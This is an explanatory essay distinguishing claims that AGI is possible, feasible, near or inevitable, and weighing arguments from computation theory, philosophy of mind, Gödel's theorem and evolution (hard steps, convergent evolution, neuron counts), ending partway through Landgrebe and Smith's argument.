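# Whether Advances in Understanding Cognition Bear on the Feasibility and Timing of AGI

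## Four claims about AGI that are often confused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program matches them at one. Several large AI companies aim to build it. People disagree about whether they can and how soon, and part of the disagreement concerns the human mind. Many argue that the brain is a physical object that thinks, and that nothing scientists have learned about it gives reason to doubt that a machine could think as well. Others reply that this proves little, because many possible things are never built or take centuries to build. A few hold that the study of cognition shows that AGI is impossible, or that it would require so many resources that nobody will manage to build it in practice.

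In much of this argument, people are discussing different claims. Someone who says "AGI is possible" may mean that no law of nature forbids it, that engineers could build it in practice, that they soon will, or that nobody can stop them. Good evidence for one claim can barely support another.

### What the words mean

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could work wherever human intelligence was needed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

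People have never agreed on what AGI covers. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out other kinds of work. Some definitions include a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which the machine must go into an average American home and make coffee, so it needs a body. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and excludes physical skills.

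The performance threshold also matters. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system that beats the median adult on every faculty they list from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all of them, and the two could arrive years apart.

By December 2026, a number theorist working with Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Models were also improving fast on long software tasks, according to a report for the testing organisation METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They were weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff, for example, found none of the evaluations that models designed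 for them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). With abilities this uneven, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how far off AGI is, because one is thinking of a system that can prove theorems and the other of one that can make coffee.

Cognition is how a person or an animal takes in, stores, reasons with and acts on information. Burnell and colleagues give a representative list of its processes: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, the production of speech and movement, planning and self-control, knowledge of one's own thinking, and problem solving and social understanding, which combine the others.

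Cognitive science studies these processes using psychology, linguistics, philosophy, computer science and other fields. Neuroscience studies the nervous system. A cognitive scientist might measure how many digits people can hold in mind, without referring to neurons, while a neuroscientist might record the cells that fire as people remember the digits.

Computationalism is the view that cognition is, or can be explained as, a form of computation. The usual sense of "computation" comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described machines that apply a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. Turing also showed that a single universal machine, given enough storage, can simulate any of them. Digital computers are universal machines in this sense. So if cognition is computation in Turing's sense, some program could carry it out on an ordinary computer, though people might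 not know how to write it or have a computer large enough to run it.

Computationalism, the view that the mind is a computational system, does not imply that the brain is laid out like a computer. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker defends computationalism against the philosopher Jerry Fodor by distinguishing it from the claim that the mind has the architecture of a Turing machine.

The claim that cognition is computation also differs from the weaker claim that it can be explained as computation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that scientists can model a process computationally even if the process is not itself computational, and he counts digestion among the functions that are not. A simulated stomach digests no food, but a simulated chess player does play chess. Most cognitive tasks seem closer to chess, since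 a model of someone's reasoning that reliably gives the right answers has performed the task. The weaker claim may therefore be enough for questions about ability.

### How the claims relate

| Claim | What it asserts | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Neither physics nor the theory of computation rules AGI out | None of the other claims |
| Feasible | People could build AGI with time, resources and knowledge they could realistically have | AGI is possible in principle |
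| Near | AGI will arrive within a stated number of years (a forecast, held with some probability) | AGI is feasible, and so possible, with at least that probability |
| Inevitable | AGI will arrive whatever people choose to do | AGI is feasible and possible, but no date follows |

If AGI exists on 1 January 2035, then somebody built it, so building it was feasible and the laws of nature allow it. These inferences do not hold in reverse. For example, engineers could probably build a bridge across the Bering Strait, but we cannot infer an opening date from that.

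The claim that AGI is near is independent of the claim that it is inevitable. A person may expect AGI within five years because companies are spending heavily on it, and also think that a treaty would stop them. Another may think that someone will inevitably build it, but not for two hundred years.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that AGI is possible in principle yet infeasible. It opens that argument with a quotation from Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Fodor is right that possibility in principle establishes little, since a flying pig would break no law of physics and that doesn't make it feasible to produce one. But his remark gives no reason to think that AGI is like a flying pig rather than an aeroplane, which was also possible in principle in 1800 and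 was later built.

People have combined these claims in different ways. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. By 1985 his claim about nearness was plainly false, but that did not change whether such machines were possible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that they were near but left their possibility open. In an old remark quoted on the online forum LessWrong's page about AGI scepticism, he said "It might happen someday", but probably not "in the next couple of centuries".

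Numbers make the point more exactly. Suppose someone is 99% sure that AGI is possible in principle and gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. That can look like hedging, or even like a contradiction. But suppose she divides 100 points of probability like this:

- 1 point: AGI is impossible.
- 20 points: it is possible, but no one could realistically build it.
- 9 points: people could build it but never do, by choice or because some catastrophe comes first.
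- 60 points: it arrives after 2035.
- 10 points: it arrives by 2035.

Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident that AGI is possible, 79% that it is feasible, 70% that it will ever arrive and 10% that it will arrive by 2035. The only rule is that her figures cannot rise from one claim to the next. For example, it would be incoherent to give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 but a 5% chance of being feasible.

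Now suppose an argument from neuroscience removes her last doubt about possibility. Her 1% for "impossible" drops to zero, her other probabilities rise in proportion, and her figure for 2035 moves from 10% to about 10.1%. For someone who started at 50% on possibility and 10% on 2035, the same argument would double the second figure to 20%. So a proof that AGI is possible can shift a forecast a good deal, but only for people who seriously doubted it. The effect in the other direction is also small. If 2035 passes without AGI, and she learns nothing else, her confidence in possibility falls from 99% to about 98.9%, and in feasibility from 79% to about 77%.

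Experts give different probabilities when asked these questions separately. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and philosophers about computers capable of subjective experience. This is a different subject from AGI, but the questions have the same structure. The median estimate was 90% that such computers are possible in principle and 73% that anyone will ever create them. The median estimates for their creation were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

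Respondents who explained the drop from 90% to 73% mentioned technical difficulty, regulation, a decision not to build such minds, and catastrophes that happen first. Both percentages may be too high, because Caviola and Saad think their sample probably leans towards people who find such minds plausible. One comment from the survey, which also applies to AGI, was that "possible" might mean free of logical contradiction or allowed by the laws of nature. The second sense is stricter and more useful.

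### Four uses for a finding about the mind

A small child can learn a new word after hearing it a few times. People who argue about AGI could use this fact about cognition in at least four ways. It is evidence about what is possible, since it shows that some physical system learns this quickly. It might suggest a method, if someone worked out how the child does it and built a machine that works the same way. It provides a measure of progress, since machines can be tested on the same task to see how far they fall short. And it might help estimate when AGI will arrive, if someone could say how fast the shortfall is shrinking.

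These uses need different kinds of knowledge. The child's ability is evidence of possibility even if no one understands the mechanism, but a method requires a great deal of understanding. The best-known early example of such a method dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that circuits of highly simplified artificial neurons could carry out combinations of logical operations, which brought an idea about brains into the theory of computing machines. A method of this kind would bear on both feasibility and timing. Its absence is harder to interpret, because ignorance about the brain is a serious obstacle if engineers can reach AGI only by copying the brain, but may hardly matter if they have another route.

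Researchers can define a measure of AGI without having a method for building it. Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system should be able to do and leave open how it does it. They also grant that some features of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have cognitive processes people lack. A low score on a human faculty is therefore a reason to look for tasks the machine will fail at. It does not by itself show that a remedy is hard to find or must resemble the human faculty.

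Turning a measure into a date requires an assumption about pace, and the date often depends mostly on that assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, both now superseded, on a scale where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. A straight line through those points rises 15 points a year and reaches 100% in 2028. But both models scored zero on one of the ten components, the long-term storage of new memories, so that component has no trend to extend. Projecting AGI in 2028 therefore means assuming that someone will solve that problem by then. Someone may, but the psychology behind the test doesn't help predict when.

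Findings about cognition bear least on the claim that AGI is inevitable. That claim depends on what companies, governments and voters would do under pressure, and a better theory of memory is poor evidence of how they would act.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Doubts about machine minds are often about consciousness, and they are easily mistaken for doubts about AGI. Older writing adds to the confusion because "strong AI" can mean either a machine with general ability or a machine with experiences. Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Intelligence concerns what a system can do, and Seth borrows a definition of it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Consciousness concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, for example, but not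 a stone.

AGI, as defined at the start, is a matter of ability, so a person can reject machine consciousness outright and still expect AGI soon. Tononi and Koch (2014) argue in *Consciousness* that consciousness depends on how a physical system's parts act on one another, and that a digital computer has almost no consciousness. They apply this even to a computer that behaves just as people do and to one that runs a faithful simulation of a human brain, and say such machines "would experience next to nothing". But their theory does not limit what these machines could do. Turing made a similar distinction in 1950, when he granted that consciousness is mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think.

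Experts disagree about whether and when machines could be conscious. The book *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth, the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among those who think machine consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100, but these figures are not forecasts of AGI.

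Doubting that a machine could be conscious is a reason to doubt its abilities only if some cognitive task requires consciousness. Seth allows that consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. Anyone who argues that it is necessary should name a task that requires it. If a machine without consciousness then performs that task, the claim is false for that task. This test is hard to run because researchers disagree about what is sufficient for consciousness, and a defender of the claim could always answer that the machine must have been conscious.

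## The case from brains and evolution that AGI is possible

People already have general intelligence, and the usual argument that AGI is possible starts from that fact. A human brain is an existence proof, meaning an actual instance that shows that a kind of thing is possible. But nobody built the brain, so its existence does not by itself show that people could make an artificial system with the same abilities. The argument needs three premises:

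1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems and obey the same laws as other matter.
3. A computer can reproduce whatever in a physical system matters for intelligent behaviour.

If all three are true, some program on some computer would match people across cognitive tasks, so AGI is possible in principle, though not necessarily feasible.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but it needs qualifying because a brain becomes intelligent over many years, inside a body and among other people. A child who grew up without company would lack many adult abilities. A defender of the argument can include the body and its surroundings in the system to reproduce, since they are physical too. The argument still holds, but there is more to reproduce.

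Anyone who denies the second premise has to hold that a nonphysical mind changes what neurons do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that it changes what neurons do. He suspects that even if consciousness does affect behaviour, a machine could reproduce those effects, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

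### What a computer can simulate

People often defend the third premise by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the mathematician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective method". A method, such as long multiplication, is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives the right result in a finite number of steps, and needs no insight from a person following it with pencil and paper.

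The Church-Turing thesis is a claim about what a human clerk can work out by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) points out that Church's and Turing's arguments for it do not support claims about simulating physical systems. Neurons do not follow a list of instructions as a clerk does, so whether a computer can reproduce what they do depends on the laws of physics.

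The physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This proposal, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is the kind of physical claim the argument needs. Deutsch counted a simulation as perfect if, with the right program, the computer's outputs would be statistically indistinguishable from the system's in every possible experiment.

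Ordinary computers fail this strict standard if physics is classical. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, according to known physics, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system.

Deutsch's machine performs some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but every function of whole numbers it can compute, a Turing machine can compute too, so it does not follow that AGI needs quantum hardware. Intelligence also does not seem to need a perfect simulation of the brain. A working brain tolerates random noise, small changes in temperature and the loss of cells, so a simulation whose errors are smaller than these disturbances should perform about as well as the original.

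The third premise can therefore rest on a weaker principle, the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Whether the thesis is true is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the three-dimensional wave equation allows behaviour that violates it, even from a starting state that a computer could calculate. Nobody knows whether such a starting state can physically occur. In support of the thesis, the logician Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic mechanism that works in discrete steps, if its parts have a minimum size and its signals a maximum speed. But his argument doesn't cover continuous systems, and the brain may be one.

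These doubts threaten the case for AGI less than they might seem to, because the third premise has to hold only for brains, and only as accurately as intelligent behaviour requires. A critic who found a system that no computer could simulate would still have to show that brains contain such a system and depend on it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object to the principle on different grounds, denying that anyone can adequately model complex systems such as brains mathematically.

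### Chalmers's emulation argument

The three premises support only possibility in principle. Chalmers's version of the argument aims at more. It concerns emulation, by which he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. The argument runs:

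1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose this span because it is cautious compared with the decades that many enthusiasts expected, but still short enough to be interesting. "Defeaters" are whatever stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a worldwide ban would count. Defeaters can't include everything that might prevent AI, because the conclusion would then be true by definition.

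Because of this clause, the argument does not imply that AGI is inevitable. Its conclusion is that AGI is feasible within a few centuries, and that people will build it if they want to and nothing goes badly wrong.

Chalmers supports the first step by appealing to biology, where every organ appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. The third step is partly a matter of definition, since an emulation that behaves like a person shows a person's abilities by doing so.

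Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Chalmers gives two reasons for it. The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and therefore any machine made of them. This is a version of Deutsch's principle, and it doesn't address how much computing power is needed. Simulating every atom in a brain might be possible in principle and still need more computing power than people will ever have. The second reason is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This is the reason that bears on feasibility, but it extrapolates from past progress. Decades of steady progress are a fair reason to expect more, but a weaker basis for predicting how far it will have gone in three hundred years.

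Chalmers did not take the argument to mean that AGI was imminent. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, not building fast enough hardware. Emulation was attractive as an argument because it seems to avoid that obstacle, since someone who copies a brain closely enough does not need to know what algorithm it uses.

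### Searle on simulating and duplicating

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected to machine minds on the grounds that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. In his Chinese room example, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. He receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to put together answers in Chinese that are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do in running the program, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain.

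The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply deny that this follows, and philosophers have argued about it for more than forty years.

That dispute hardly matters if AGI is defined by ability, because the example assumes that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker would. A machine that could do the same for every cognitive task would be an AGI whether or not it understood anything. Chalmers likewise stipulates that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He also holds that a system with the same computational structure as a brain would understand and be conscious, but the emulation argument does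 not depend on this.

Searle accepted that a computer could simulate the brain, and in a 1992 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he called this "demonstrably" true. His reason was poor, since he took it to follow from Church's thesis about effective methods, but the concession shows that he was not disputing what machines can do. Nor did he object to the idea of artificial minds. In *Minds, brains, and programs* he writes that "only a machine could think", because he regards brains as machines and allows that another machine might share their causal powers.

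The storm comparison fits few cognitive tasks. Most are like chess, which a simulated player can really play. If a task needs physical effects, such as lifting a cup, engineers can connect the computer to a robot.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose challenge the third premise more directly. They use a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that human mathematicians can do something no computer can.

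Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system that contains basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. If the system proved G, G would be false, and proving this falsehood would lead the system into contradiction. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

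In 1961 Lucas turned this into an argument about minds. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to a formal system. Suppose someone claims that a particular computer accurately models a human mathematician. The mathematician can construct the sentence G for that computer and see that it is true, although the computer cannot prove it. So the model is wrong, and the same reasoning applies to any other computer. Penrose developed the argument further and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

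The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see G is true. The theorem shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of familiar axioms, but nobody has explained how anyone could know it for a system complicated enough to model everything in a mathematician's head.

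Mathematicians can be wrong about consistency even in simpler cases. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on logical axioms that he took to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. People also hold inconsistent beliefs. If an accurate model of a mathematician would be inconsistent too, Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

Chalmers also argues that even if Lucas and Penrose are right, AGI does not have to be an ordinary computer. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system, so if it uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build devices that use them too. The Gödel argument would then refute the third premise without ruling out AGI. It would still matter a good deal for feasibility, because AI companies run their models on conventional digital chips, which would be the wrong hardware.

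The argument also has little bearing on performance. A machine can match people at cognitive tasks without asserting its own Gödel sentence, which few people could do either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 lies entirely within a formal system, so Gödel's theorem leaves a great deal of difficult mathematics within reach of machines, whatever its other limits on them.

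### How much it counts that research has found no obstacle

Many people argue more loosely that AGI is possible because scientists have studied the mind and brain for well over a century and have found nothing there that a machine could not have. The strength of this argument depends on how likely scientists were to find such a thing if it existed.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that human intelligence depends on a non-computable ingredient, meaning some process in the brain that no computer can simulate closely enough. Suppose also that research to date had a 50% chance of revealing this ingredient if it exists, and no chance of "revealing" it if it does not. Now imagine 100 equally likely cases:

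- In 20 cases the ingredient exists. Research reveals it in 10 of them and misses it in the other 10.
- In 80 cases there is no ingredient, and research finds none.

Researchers find nothing in 90 of the cases, and the ingredient exists in 10 of those 90. So finding nothing lowers the probability from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%. In symbols:

P(ingredient | nothing found) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.11

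The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance that research would have revealed the ingredient. If that chance were 90%, the probability would fall from 20% to about 2%. If it were 5%, the probability would fall only to about 19%.

There are reasons to think that research was unlikely to detect a subtle non-computable ingredient in the brain. Deutsch pointed out that no experiment can directly show that a system is beyond simulation, because nobody can rule out all of the infinitely many possible programs. Scientists would have to infer it from a well-tested physical theory. Most research on cognition also wasn't looking for such an ingredient. A psychologist who measures how many digits people can remember, for example, would get the same results whether or not neurons did something non-computable.

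Computational models of single neurons have predicted their behaviour well, which counts against any large departure from computable physics in the brain, though the models may still be wrong in small ways that matter. Success in AI is also evidence, because each time an ordinary computer performs a task that people thought needed a special human faculty, one fewer task could depend on a non-computable ingredient in the brain. This evidence has grown quickly and is probably now stronger than the evidence from neuroscientists' failure to find such an ingredient.

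Even if the ingredient would make AGI impossible, the fall from 20% to 11% would raise a 10% forecast for AGI by 2035 to only about 11%.

### The argument from evolution

The existence of brains shows that intelligence is physically possible. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. How brains arose may also indicate how hard intelligence is to produce. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding of what it was making, and Chalmers argues that human engineers, who can plan, should be able to do the same much faster. He suggests specifying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

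Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, engineers rerun something like evolution on a computer, which raises the question of how much computation that would take. In the second, creating intelligence cannot be extremely hard, since a blind process did it, so engineers will probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom note that the second version needs independent grounds for some confidence in engineers. It also assumes that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce.

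Evolution produced human intelligence, but that fact does not show how likely it was to do so. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two scenarios. In the first, there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the second, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and intelligence develops on only 1 in 10^1000 of such planets. In both scenarios, any people who look into their own history will find that evolution produced them, because nobody is around to observe the planets where it failed. They therefore cannot infer from this which scenario they are in.

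This is an observation selection effect. Intelligence evolving on Earth still shows that intelligence is possible, because a single example is enough, but we can't infer from it that intelligence was easy to evolve.

#### Two ways of reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether the selection effect removes that inference completely. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. A woman who knows all this wakes up and finds she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

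Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she had been picked at random from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of being in one of them if it landed tails. So heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, her existence is also evidence that there are many people. Before she looks at her room number, she should therefore think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Her room number then exactly cancels this out, so she ends up at 50% for each.

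These assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-sampling, if she counts herself among all intelligent beings that evolved, she learns nothing from the fact that they evolved. Under self-indication, she should strongly favour the scenario with more observers like her, which is the one where intelligence evolves easily. She should do so even if the biological evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one.

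Getting that much confidence from almost no evidence is suspicious. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under the same assumption, anyone who gave any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us would become certain of it. A case for AGI should not depend on a disputed principle with such consequences. It is safer to assume self-sampling and ask what else we can learn from biology.

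#### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever human intelligence requires, but not that any other lineage did. So if an ability evolved separately in animals outside our line of descent, that is evidence that it was not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line that led to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

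Studies of brain development suggest that birds and mammals reached similar abilities by partly different routes. In one of several papers comparing them in *Science* in February 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues traced how circuits that process sensory information develop in chickens, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar jobs in adult animals, but their neurons arise in different places and at different times in the embryo, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them independently. If so, there is more than one way to build such a circuit, and a designer could succeed by finding any of them.

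Shulman and Bostrom describe limits on what such cases can show. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the evolution of the first nervous systems could still have been extremely unlikely. The octopus and the crow may also use methods that work well for them but do not extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods do not extend to writing history. Nobody has found a second species with fully human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving. Humans, for example, have taken the role of dominant tool user and driven many species to extinction.

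Convergent evolution makes it unlikely that evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems was extremely hard. It provides much less evidence about how hard the earlier and later steps were.

#### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve on a planet like Earth than the Sun's lifetime allows. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence typically took far less time than the Sun allows, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about the same time, that would be an odd coincidence, since evolution and the burning of stars seem to have little to do with each other. Carter concluded that most such planets never produce intelligence, and that on the rare planets that do, it would tend to appear late.

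On this model, evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares these steps to locks. In his example, people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks take minutes on average, and others take ten or a hundred hours. Among the successful attempts, the hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, even if one of them takes a million years on average, because anyone who spent longer on a hard lock ran out of time.

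We therefore cannot tell from the fossil record how hard a step was, but we can use it to limit how many there were. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. More recent estimates suggest that Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, so about four-fifths of the available time has passed. If there were seven hard steps, then of the planets that complete them all in time, about 0.8 to the power 7, or 21%, would finish as early as Earth did. With twenty steps, about 1% would. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

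*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

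Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. A newcomer may take over the available resources and prevent anything similar from evolving again. Or an innovation may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis from free-living bacteria only once, over a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired it separately, some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, probably nobody would have recognised what they were.

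Humans may also have evolved late because Earth had too little oxygen for them earlier. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. If oxygen caused the delay, Carter's coincidence can be explained without improbable evolutionary steps.

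Mills and colleagues say they offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Hanson defended the model in a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, arguing that three to nine hard steps explain most of the timing reasonably well.

This dispute matters more for the search for life on other planets than for AGI. Four of the five candidate steps involved problems that engineers do not face. AI designers do not have to invent metabolism or wait for oxygen to build up in the air. Even if the origin of life was a one-in-a-trillion accident, that would be no reason to think that intelligence is hard for engineers to design. Only the last candidate, the origin of human intelligence, bears directly on AGI.

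#### The human brain as a large primate brain

Mills and colleagues report that researchers have struggled to find any single trait that explains human technology and is unique to humans. Tool use, communication, social learning and abstraction all appear in other species to some degree. If human intelligence required a rare and intricate invention, we might expect to find mental abilities with no precedent in other animals, or a new kind of structure in the human brain.

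The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found something similar when she counted the brain's cells. She dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counted the nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size, and she described it as a scaled-up primate brain. Primates have an advantage here because their neurons stay small and densely packed as their brains get larger. In rodents, larger brains have larger and more thinly spread neurons, so a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh more than 30 kilograms.

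Her finding makes it less likely that human intelligence depends on an entirely new type of brain, and it fits with the estimate of at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But cell counts show little about how neurons connect, and a small change in wiring or development could have mattered as much as the increase in number. The location of the neurons matters too. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

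The finding doesn't establish that making AI systems larger will be enough to reach AGI, though some people take it as a sign that it will. That conclusion would follow only if today's systems, like an ape's brain, already had a design that only needed to be enlarged. Nervous systems evolved for hundreds of millions of years before there was a primate brain to enlarge, and cell counts cannot show whether engineers have reached a comparable starting point.

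## Arguments that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Some critics accept that the brain is a physical object but deny that anyone can reproduce its abilities in a program. They argue that a program can only apply rules or equations, and that nobody can find any that describe human behaviour accurately enough.

### Dreyfus on symbolic AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early argument of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI research was then symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote down facts and rules for a program to reason from. Dreyfus disputed four assumptions behind this method: that the brain works by discrete on-off operations, that the mind follows formal rules, that people could state everything they know in such rules, and that the world consists of separate facts that someone could list.

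Dreyfus thought that human understanding depends on skills people acquire by living in the world. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) summarises Dreyfus's argument that a computer cannot acquire human-like intelligence because it has no body, childhood or cultural practice.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, replied that a better title for Dreyfus's book would have been "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't ...". A modern language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules of common sense into it, so Dreyfus's objections to hand-written rules mostly don't apply to it.

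Dreyfus's point about bodies and upbringing still applies, and Fjelland thinks that ChatGPT had the same weaknesses Dreyfus described fifty years earlier. But language models learn from text by people who had bodies and childhoods. Testing the models can show how far such text makes up for their lack of both.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more ambitious argument, which is meant to cover systems that learn. They set it out in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it and reply to objections. In outline:

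1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

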